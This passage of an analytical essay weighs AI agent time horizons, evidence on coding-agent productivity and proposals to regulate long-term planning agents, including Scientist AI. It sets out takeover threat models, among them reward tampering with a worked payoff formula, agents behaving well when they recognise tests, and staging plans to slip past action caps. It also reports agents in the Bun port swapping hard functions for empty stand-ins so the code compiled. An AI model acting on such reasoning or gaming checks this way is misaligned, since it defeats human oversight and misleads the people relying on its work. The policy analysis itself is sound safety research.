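| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 | 0 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 960 | – | at least 4 |

The figures near the bottom of the table are uncertain because, as of January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, so its current values differ somewhat from those in the table.

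A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not how far ahead the agent plans. The agent usually finishes several times faster than that.

Suppose that in early 2025 a regulator had banned agents from any task that would take a skilled person more than an hour. The rule would have cost almost nothing at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour, so the ban would have removed only tasks at which it failed more often than not. But the same rule would now rule out everything between one hour and at least sixteen. With a ceiling C and a horizon H, the number of doublings lost is

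log₂(H/C),

which for Mythos Preview is at least log₂ 16, or 4. The loss also keeps growing. METR's January estimates give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and at that pace a fixed ceiling falls behind by another four doublings each year. At the slower pace METR found for the whole period since 2019, one doubling in 196 days, it falls behind by nearly two.

The cost of a fixed ceiling on task length rises as models improve, but probably more slowly than their time horizons. A customer loses only the long tasks that nobody can divide into short ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the ceiling would not affect those. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem. The loss is also smaller for buyers who need reliable work, because an agent fails half the time on tasks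 at its 50% horizon. METR adds that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

### A large job done by many agents

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a job far above any such ceiling. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges outside customers.

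Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Assuming an engineer costs $250,000 a year, they would have cost $750,000, between four and five times as much as the agents. But he says he would never have given three engineers that job, and the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. In that case, agents made possible a project that nobody would otherwise have paid for, and comparing wages misses part of their value.

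The translated program passed all of Bun's existing tests before Sumner merged it. He reports 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and says the new version fixes 128 bugs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the translated version since June, and the programmer Willison (2026) found convincing signs of this when he inspected his copy.

This is only one project, and Sumner, who described it, has an interest in the result. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that Anthropic had not yet released. The job also suited agents unusually well. They had a complete original to copy and a test suite with about a million checks, which was written in a language that did not need translating.

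Sumner himself decided to translate everything at once and keep the old structure. He then spent about three hours working out with Claude how to write each Zig pattern in Rust, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. After that, he ran loops in which one copy of the model wrote code, two others checked it for faults, and another corrected them.

He watched the loops for most of the 11 days and had Claude change them when they went wrong. Two minutes into the first full run, some agents were undoing others' work. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, the agents began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins.

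Claude did some of the planning. It wrote the loops from his instructions and worked out where to move pieces of code that depended on each other in a circle. But most copies had small jobs. If three engineer-years come to 5,400 working hours, each of the port's 6,502 commits (saved sets of changes) represents about 50 minutes of human work on average. Some surely represent much more, but the average suggests that much of the port could have gone ahead under a one-hour limit on each agent, with a person and a script keeping the overall plan. A one-hour limit on the whole system would have stopped it. As with Carlsmith's automated chief executive, a rule has to specify whether it covers each part or the whole system.

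### A company that set out to double its output

Evidence from ordinary use is less dramatic. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

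Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Because some of that rise may have had nothing to do with AI, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI and compared that with the change among colleagues over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the company's April 2026 level of use. Developers gained about 12% when they started and the rest as they used the tools more.

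The size of the gain is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also found a gain of about 44% in code collections created since 2022. The gain in older collections was only 12%, which was also not clearly different from zero.

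Spending rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for Claude Code went from $42 to $856 per developer, about twenty times as much, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. If AI caused the whole increase, each extra pull request cost roughly $45, not counting developers' time. For a developer who costs the company $15,000 a month (again an assumed figure), $856 is less than 6% of that cost. The agents would pay for themselves even if the true gain were near the bottom of the estimates, provided the extra work was useful.

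This is good evidence that a company will pay for coding agents, but weaker evidence of how much they are worth. The company set no spending limits, so developers never had to choose between more AI and something else. The researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. They also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. None of their checks could show whether the added code was valuable to the company's customers.

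The study also cannot show that long autonomous work produced the gain, because its records do not include how long an agent ran before someone stepped in. Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon more than five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its successor, Opus 4.6, both came out during the study period. If longer horizons raised output, it should have jumped after those releases. The researchers looked for such jumps but could not separate them from the general rise in AI use, since a made-up release date in August 2025 seemed to have just as large an effect.

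### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, May 2026) comes closer to separating supervised help from autonomous work. It uses data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compares what the two did next.

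One study divides AI coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work alone on an assigned task until it is finished. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the total gain to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to about 180%.

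Each generation's contribution is its level divided by the level before it. Supervised agents multiplied commits by 2.4/1.4, or about 1.7, while autonomous agents multiplied them by 2.8/2.4, or about 1.17. By this measure, most of the gain from agents came from those working with a developer present.

The difference is sharper for releases, the finished versions that developers publish. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and supervised agents raised them by 20%, which compound to about 32%. The total for all three generations is 30%, which leaves almost nothing for autonomous agents, allowing for rounding. Demirer and colleagues do not report this result, which is calculated from their published averages. Autonomous agents are the newest of the tools, and developers had had less time to learn to use them. The study covers mostly public code, so it misses much of the software that companies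 write for themselves or sell to other businesses.

The gains from software agents generally shrink between writing code and customers using it. Supervised agents raised the number of lines written by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. More new applications appeared in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. These applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

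Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human work that AI has not sped up, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, so extra code is a poor substitute for missing reviewers. Jones and Tonetti assume a similar value, 0.3, but for tasks across the whole economy rather than stages in making one product.

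These bottlenecks make extra autonomy less valuable today, because code that an agent writes overnight still has to wait for a reviewer. But they also give companies a reason to remove the reviewer. The company that He and colleagues studied had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It responded by using AI to review more of them. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. People left a written comment on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, though this would not reveal slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

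*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has similar data for open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. The human review rate was about 80% for pull requests without such traces and typically about eight percentage points lower for those with them. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. But among developers classed as operators of agent fleets, the review rate fell below 30%. Part of that difference predates the agents, since the same group's rate was only about 50% at the start of 2024.

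This kind of pressure follows from Branwen's argument based on Amdahl's law. A rule requiring people to review agents' work might therefore have cost the company little in early 2025 but a lot by April 2026.

### How much freedom customers allow

Outside programming, most companies gave their agents little autonomy in 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders between April and November of that year. They based their main results on the 86 respondents whose systems were already in use or on trial. The systems came from 26 fields, including banking, health care and retail.

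Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 cases covered by interviews, the developers had set the order of work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but cannot change the order of the tasks or choose a different goal. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without such a structure, and that agent worked in an isolated test environment with strict checks on its output.

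Among respondents who had compared their agent with other ways of doing the job, 83% preferred the agent. Teams whose agents took minutes to respond said the agents were still about ten times faster than people. So a large part of the market was paying for AI that acts in small steps along a route a person had designed. The makers of such products would have lost almost nothing by excluding open-ended planning, because they had already excluded it.

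Their reason for doing so may not last. The teams limited their agents mainly because the agents were not reliable enough over longer runs, and respondents most often ranked reliability as their top problem. The study ended in the month Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and more reliable models may since have led some teams to loosen their limits. Pan and colleagues think human oversight could last as a deliberate design choice, but they have no later data to test this. Their sample also leans towards people in their own professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

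Programmers give agents more freedom, though still less than the models could use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the service through which other companies use Anthropic's models. A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in the autumn and more than 45 minutes in early January, then became slightly shorter.

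The effect of a ceiling depends heavily on how it is defined. In January 2026, a one-hour limit on uninterrupted running time would have affected fewer than one Claude Code turn in a thousand. A one-hour limit on task length, measured by how long a person would take, would have ruled out most of the tasks that Opus 4.5 had newly made possible. Counting turns also understates the importance of long ones. If 999 turns lasted 45 seconds each and one lasted an hour, the hour-long turn would make up about 7% of the running time, and it might well be the turn the customer cared about most.

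Anthropic compares the longest turns with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. It acknowledges that the turns measure the agent's running time, while METR's estimate measures the time a person would need, but it still concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. This is an AI company's account of its own customers, and the company used Claude to classify much of the data. But like Pan and colleagues, it concludes that customers were using less autonomy in practice than developers could supply.

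Users give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to stepping in when something looks wrong. This still requires someone to watch, which is harder when one person runs 64 agents.

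People can use an agent heavily without leaving it to work alone for long. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The median turn lasts under a minute, so much of that time must consist of frequent exchanges between the user and the agent. These customers are evidently paying for a tool they use mostly for short tasks.

### How much of the value comes from planning

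None of these studies compares two models that are equally good at programming but differ in their ability to plan. We would need that comparison to estimate how much planning is worth. Without it, readers can easily mistake growth in time horizons for growth in planning ability, when much of it may have another cause.

METR's paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. Greater reliability alone could lengthen an agent's horizon, even if the agent looked no further ahead. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then pⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, while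 one that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of finishing one of 693 steps, ten times as many.

Real agents can recover from mistakes, which involves some planning. An agent whose repair has failed must predict what other repairs would do and choose between them. That is agentic planning by Carlsmith's definition, and a coding agent that could not do it would be much less useful. A developer who removed planning altogether would probably lose most of what makes these products better than autocomplete. In Demirer and colleagues' figures, supervised agents account for the largest part of the gain in commits.

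However, the planning that customers demonstrably pay for is narrow. It concerns the code in front of the agent and usually ends when the task does. People often make the larger decisions themselves. When Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason, in 35% of cases, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. Sumner chose the approach for Bun, and most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed set the order of work before the agent began. In each case, a person made the longest-range plan, and the customer got useful work from the system.

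Strategic awareness contributes even less to the products in these studies. An agent can translate a file, repair a memory leak or check an insurance claim without knowing what would happen if it gained power. Keeping that knowledge out of a general model may be hard, as Carlsmith argues, but the evidence from software gives little reason to think programmers would miss it.

That finding may not apply to other kinds of work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's service for other companies, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programming has automatic tests that quickly show whether a step worked, so an agent can do well by trying something and checking the result. Someone who negotiates a merger or plans a five-year investment gets no such feedback and has to think further ahead about how other people will respond.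 Long planning horizons and strategic awareness should be worth most in those jobs, but so far customers have bought little AI labour to do them.

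## The proposal to ban long-term planning agents

A ban on AI systems that plan far ahead would cost less now than it might in a few years, because customers still buy little long-range planning. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed such a ban in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*. They want governments to stop developers from building "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. The lead author, Michael Cohen, studies AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley. His four co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

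Cohen explained the proposal in a September 2024 interview on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. He defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and choose between them based on its estimate of how well each would serve a goal over a long period. Cohen says that some of these agents would in theory be "magnificent", but he would still ban all the highly capable ones for now because nobody knows how to build the good ones reliably.

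### Why an agent might take control of its own reward

The argument mainly concerns reinforcement learning, a training method that gives a system a numerical reward for good results and adjusts the system to earn more. Suppose an agent runs a warehouse, and each evening a manager types in a score as its reward. The agent can get high scores by doing good work, but it would also get them if it typed them in itself. A clever agent will consider that possibility, and if it would lose little by trying, it has a reason to try. Once it controls the score, the main remaining threat is that people will take control back. It can always make that slightly less likely by using more energy and materials, so it never has a reason to stop. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

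Cohen lists the assumptions behind this conclusion. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and it must act rationally when it is uncertain. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with its reward would benefit it, and it must not lose too much by experimenting to find out. A takeover must also be possible. He does not claim that developers are likely to build an agent that meets all these conditions.

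The assumption about tampering is the easiest to doubt. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences for life, although evolution and upbringing shaped them partly through pleasure and pain. Cohen agrees that the assumption fits people less well, and says we do not understand the brain well enough to explain why. He replies that an agent that considers many possibilities for what brings reward will get more of it in a complicated world, so better training methods should tend to produce such agents. But training might also produce an agent that pursues something other than reward, like Carlsmith's maze program that looks for green arrows. Cohen's argument would not predict what that agent would do, but this would give us little reason to trust the agent.

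Planning far ahead matters to the argument because a takeover uses up time in which the agent could have been earning reward. A simplified calculation, which is not Cohen's, shows how much. Let the highest possible reward be 1 a day, and suppose the agent averages c a day under supervision. A takeover attempt occupies it for T days without reward and succeeds with probability s. Success brings the full reward from then on, and failure brings nothing. Over a planning horizon of H days, good behaviour earns cH and the attempt earns s(H − T) on average. The attempt pays only if s is greater than c and

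H > sT / (s − c).

If c is 0.8, s is 0.9 and T is 30, an agent gains from attempting a takeover only if it looks more than 270 days ahead, so one with a horizon of 100 days would do better to carry on working. If a more capable agent needed only one day for the takeover, any horizon over nine days would be long enough. A regulator therefore could not set a permanent threshold, in days, for "long-term", because the shortest dangerous horizon falls as agents become more capable.

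### Why they do not trust tests

An alternative to a ban is to test each agent and license the safe ones. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from Cohen's institute at Berkeley, describes why such testing is difficult. Testers want to know whether an agent would escape human control if it could, but giving it a real chance to escape is too dangerous. They can give it a fake chance, for example in a simulation, but an agent that recognises the fake has an incentive to behave well so that it is released.

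The strength of this objection depends on how often a test fools a dangerous agent into revealing itself. Suppose each test has an independent chance d of doing so. If the agent passes n tests, the odds that it is dangerous are multiplied by (1 − d)ⁿ. When d is 10%, fifty passes make the odds nearly 200 times smaller, which is strong evidence. Passing provides no evidence if d is zero, however many tests there are. Cohen expects d to fall to zero once agents can recognise tests, and he warns that researchers could publish hundreds of successful papers before that happens. His case against testing therefore depends on situational awareness, and it is much weaker for an agent that demonstrably cannot tell a test from ordinary use.

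### Applying the rule

If good test results cannot clear an agent, a regulator has to judge it by how developers built it. The definition covers algorithms designed to plan, so it fits a system that developers reward for results a year away. It fits less well when planning emerges by accident, which Carlsmith thinks could happen in a model trained to predict text. A regulator worried about those systems would have to examine what training produced as well as what the developer intended.

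One way to judge whether an agent plans "long-term" is to inspect its training settings. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, all future steps together count as much as about 100 immediate ones, so the system effectively looks about 100 steps ahead. That is under two minutes if it acts every second and over three months if it acts once a day. But the setting only describes what training rewarded, and the finished system may have learned longer-term aims.

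Cohen and colleagues would count a system as "sufficiently capable" to be dangerous if its developer used enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone has seen them. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that they do not say how much is enough, and that the only specific criterion they suggest is training compute, the number of calculations used in training. In the interview, Cohen acknowledged that this is a crude measure. He first suggested a safe limit of ten to the power of twenty-something operations, then said it might be thirty-something.

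That range is very wide. Osogami estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Llama would exceed a limit of 10²⁵, while a limit of 10³⁰ would allow models trained with 25,000 times as much computing as Llama. So how much would be lost under the ban depends at least as much on the limit as on the definition of planning.

The proposal also includes mandatory reporting, and controls on production to prevent anyone from building banned agents. To apply the rule, a regulator would need to know at least how much computing a developer used, what the training rewarded, and how far ahead the rewarded results lay. The last two matter because a regulator cannot tell a long-term planner from a translation model of the same size by the amount of computing alone.

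Controls on resources would mainly target specialised chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, describes what states might do: prohibit training runs above a threshold, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips went only there. If dangerous models already existed, governments would also have to monitor the running of models, even on small clusters. Such a regime restricts all large training runs, so without exemptions it would sacrifice far more than a ban on planners alone. Cohen suggests that the United States could sign treaties with other countries that include verification, or restrict their access to hardware, though whether rivals would comply is a separate problem.

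### A route planner and a coding agent

The proposed ban would not cover a route planner, even though it produces plans and picks the one with the earliest arrival, because it plans only hours ahead and takes little computing to build. The ban applies only to systems with both a long horizon and dangerous capabilities, so it would also allow a program that projected road traffic for thirty years. Game-playing programs and ordinary pension calculators should be allowed for the same reason.

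It is harder to say whether the ban would cover a present-day coding agent. The agent plans, since it predicts what a repair will do before choosing it, and its underlying model may well exceed a low compute limit. The answer then depends on its time horizon. If the developer rewarded it only for finishing the current task, a regulator could reasonably decide that it does not plan for the long term, even when the task would take a person a week. An agent rewarded for keeping a product profitable over several years would be close to the central case of what Cohen wants to stop. On this reading, most of what programmers pay for today would be legal. The losses would come in company management, long-term investment and military strategy, where a capable system might be valuable because it planned further ahead than people do.

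### Limiting autonomous action

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, shares the worry about long-term planners but thinks training compute is the wrong thing to count. Much of a modern agent's reasoning ability comes from computation done while it is in use, such as searching through many possible plans. But regulators can't easily count that computation, because an agent may store the results of one run and use them in another, and several people may run copies in parallel without knowing of each other.

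He would instead cap the number of actions an agent can take in a row before a person steps in. A developer would submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed cap, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. In the simplest version, a regulator with good evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk would allow sequences of T. The count could include only actions that affect the outside world, not internal reasoning. When several agents work together, the cap would apply to their combined actions.

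This would leave many AI systems in use. Most of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey already stopped for a person within ten steps, so a cap of around ten might barely have affected them. The port of Bun would have needed a much higher cap. Osogami says his rule is meant to slow the growth of autonomy. If the rule were taken literally and each extra action took a week to approve, going from 10 actions to 1,000 would take about 19 years.

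The cap also offers only limited protection. An agent with 20 possible actions has about ten trillion possible sequences of ten, so the evidence can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A patient agent could behave well through every short sequence while carrying out a five-year plan in stages, if the people approving each stage did not recognise the overall plan. One action can also start a program that does thousands of things. A cap probably works better against agents that make mistakes than against agents that scheme. Osogami presents the idea as a baseline for further research.

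### Stopping short of full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) judge whether a system should be built by how much it controls, which they rank on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on how the program runs. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths, then picks tools and their settings, and then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. They object only to building systems at the top level, and think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

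Coding agents routinely write and run new code, so on the scale alone, the rule would remove the most successful agents on the market. But elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt an agent that is confined to a test environment or asks permission. How much would be lost under the rule depends mostly on which definition it uses. Mitchell and colleagues say they find no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents, which is plausible for unconstrained agents but hard to defend if ordinary coding agents are included.

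Their line also permits some systems that Cohen would ban. For example, an agent could manage a company's money for ten years and stay below the top level if it used only functions that people had written for it. The table applies the three proposals to several products, with entries inferred from the published criteria.

| Product | Cohen and colleagues | Osogami | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
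| Route planner | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Insurance agent with a fixed order of work | Probably allowed | Allowed within the cap | Allowed |
| Coding agent that finishes one task at a time | Probably allowed, depending on its training | Allowed within the cap | Allowed only if constraints hold |
| Dozens of coding agents working for days | Probably allowed, depending on their training | Needs a high cap | Allowed only if constraints hold |
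| Highly capable agent trained to raise profits over five years | Banned | Allowed with regular human checks | Allowed if it cannot write and run code freely |

A regulator could also try to measure agency itself. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest measuring three traits from a model's internal activity: how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Developers could then adjust each trait. An agent in critical infrastructure might keep its persistence but have little independence, and a hard ceiling would apply to every system. If this worked, it would preserve more usefulness than a ban, but Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) had already suggested a legal threshold that would keep systems above some level of agency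 out of sectors such as energy, finance and health care.

### What the law has done

The American and European measures that Osogami reviewed in 2025 rely mainly on training compute. His paper and Boddy and Joseph's both present limits on autonomy or agency as something regulators have yet to adopt. Neither paper describes a jurisdiction that limits planning or autonomy as such, so neither can show from a jurisdiction's experience what such limits sacrifice.

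Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Models above that threshold are legal, but their developers have duties such as technical documentation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to meet those duties. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that produced the code. The chairs expected the code's safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

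The code handles dangerous abilities through testing and risk assessment. Signatories agree to use test methods that minimise deception by the model (quoted in Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025). They also agree to base decisions about developing and releasing a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). A company could therefore develop and release a long-term planner if it judged the risks acceptable. If Cohen is right about capable agents, that judgement would rest on tests that such an agent could recognise as tests.

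In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order also relied heavily on training compute, and President Trump later repealed it. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with mass casualties and damage of at least half a billion dollars. Cohen supported it but said it was hardly about loss of control. Companies' own policies do mention autonomy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes thresholds for abilities such as autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without help. The policies call for stronger security and safeguards when a model approaches a threshold. Voluntary standards have been similarly mild. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) quotes the proposed ban and takes it seriously, but only advises developers to use great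 caution.

### The lost usefulness and Cohen's answer

In the Center for AI Policy interview, host Jakub Kraus asked how the ban could avoid covering models that help people. Cohen replied that it will certainly stop some harmless systems. He said research could reduce the number by showing which agents would escape if given the chance, but he is not optimistic about finding a very precise boundary between dangerous and harmless systems, and he thinks governments must act before one is found. He would relax the rules as the science improved.

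He would also exempt two large groups of systems. The first is those trained with too little computing power to be dangerous. The second is those that purely imitate people, however well, because a perfect imitation of a human produces only what a human might have done. He says many such imitators working together would be rather like an organisation of humans.

Exempting imitators could save much of the economic value, because growth in Sytsma's model comes largely from adding AI workers, even ones no more skilled than people. But today's chatbots are not pure imitators. Cohen calls them an "unholy hybrid" that gets most of its strength from human text, with some reinforcement learning added. AlphaGo started by copying human moves but needed search and self-play to beat the best players, so a purely imitative coding agent might be noticeably worse than the ones now on sale. Cohen also concedes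 that retraining an imitator towards another goal might unlock abilities it had not been showing. A regulator would have to watch for such retraining, which may need far less computing than the original training.

Cohen has proposed another substitute, called Boxed Myopic AI. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens. It can understand the outside world but gains nothing by influencing it. He thinks people could build it, but admits it would be inconvenient for work that needs constant contact with the economy. It might suit a scientist who wants advice on an experiment, but it would be useless for trading shares.

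Whether the remaining loss is worth accepting depends on the risk. In Sytsma's model, a decision-maker fairly tolerant of risk would give up all AI workers to avoid a chance of total loss above roughly 10%. If banning long-term planning agents meant giving up only a tenth as much, the same decision-maker would support the ban once the chance exceeded about 1%. Nobody has measured the loss from a ban or the chance of total loss, and advocates of the ban still have to show that the exempted systems could do most of the useful work. In *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that today's general-purpose agents are "undeniably useful", and propose Scientist AI, a system designed to have no goals, as a safer alternative.

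## Scientist AI: a system designed to have no goals

Banning long-term planners would mean giving up much less if systems without goals could do most of the same work. An early proposal for such a system was Karnofsky's tool AI, which computes the best action as an agent would, but displays it with the likely consequences and the next-best options instead of carrying it out. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a related idea, a network of AI services that each have a bounded task, budget and running time. One service might translate documents while another designs circuits. Together they could do whatever a general agent can do, including building new services.

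Both proposals leave some of the danger in place. A tool that searches for the best action ranks plans against a target, so its advice will reflect any flaw in the target. A network of services can also behave like an agent, as Carlsmith's automated chief executive does. The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in February 2025 estimates how likely statements are to be true. It does not search for the best action unless someone builds that search around it.

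### From theories to probabilities

Scientist AI has two parts. The world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, in the form of statements about causes and effects. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and to theories that are short. The inference machine uses the weighted theories to answer questions. A user supplies a question X and a possible answer Y, and the machine returns the probability of Y. If D is the data and T is a theory,

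P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D),

where the sum runs over all the theories. The weight P(T | D) is proportional to the probability of the data under T, multiplied by a factor that halves with each extra bit needed to write T down.

Suppose a bridge has a crack that ordinary wear and a faulty weld explain equally well. If wear is the cause, the bridge will not collapse this year, but if the weld is the cause, there is a 20% chance that it will. Scientist AI should put the chance of collapse at 10%, whereas a model that had settled on wear would put it at zero.

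Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate the answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would bring the network closer to the correct probability, making it both safer and more accurate. But researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in specialised fields. Systems built around an explicit world model have also generally done worse when they had to learn the model than when programmers could supply it, as with the rules of Go. Scientist AI might therefore predict less accurately than an ordinary language model, and its users would lose that accuracy in addition to whatever they lose because the system lacks agency.

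Most of the training data would be text by people, who lie, make mistakes and have ambitions. The system would treat each text as an event to explain. From a press release about a new pill, it would learn for certain only that the company claimed the pill works. The company might have made that claim because the pill does work, because it wants to sell pills, or both. An ordinary language model, by contrast, learns to continue the press release in the company's voice.

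### What the system lacks and what it keeps

Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency: affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it, and goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. They argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI keeps intelligence, removes goal-directedness, and limits affordances to reporting probabilities. It also has no built-in situational awareness, though a user could describe its situation in a question.

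Scientist AI therefore mainly excludes motives rather than knowledge. It could know how coups succeed and predict what a power-seeking agent would do over the next ten years, but it would not use that knowledge to plan for itself. It could still give advice on business strategy, unlike a system that its developer had kept ignorant of power. But a regulator could not confirm that it was safe by testing for missing knowledge, and would have to rely on evidence about how the developer trained it.

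### Keeping goals out

The most important safeguard is that the developer trains the system to explain a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what happens after someone uses an answer. A weather model scored on last year's records can't improve its score by changing the weather. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this property consequence invariance in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Under consequence invariance, the developer also can't choose between versions of the system based on how well they performed after release. Later events can enter the data only for a new training run.

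The system would also keep no memory between questions, because a goal needs memory to persist. Users would have to supply the relevant history each time.

Another safeguard deals with self-fulfilling predictions. If a trusted system announced that a bank would probably fail, depositors might withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If the system announced that the bank was safe, the bank might survive. Either forecast would be correct, so a system free to choose between them could steer events without making a false prediction. Users can avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. But that forecast may be wrong once people read it, so the safeguard makes the system less useful where forecasts matter most to the people involved.

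The preference for short theories should also count against theories with a hidden agenda, because describing the agenda takes extra instructions. Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less likely before any data is considered. However, this argument applies only to the theories, and the neural network that approximates the calculation could still acquire a goal that is not in any of them.

The 2026 paper tries to show that this is unlikely. Its main result is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

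P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

All the predictors that random initial settings could produce can be sorted into groups whose members fit the data about equally well. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated misjudgements, and they expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm.

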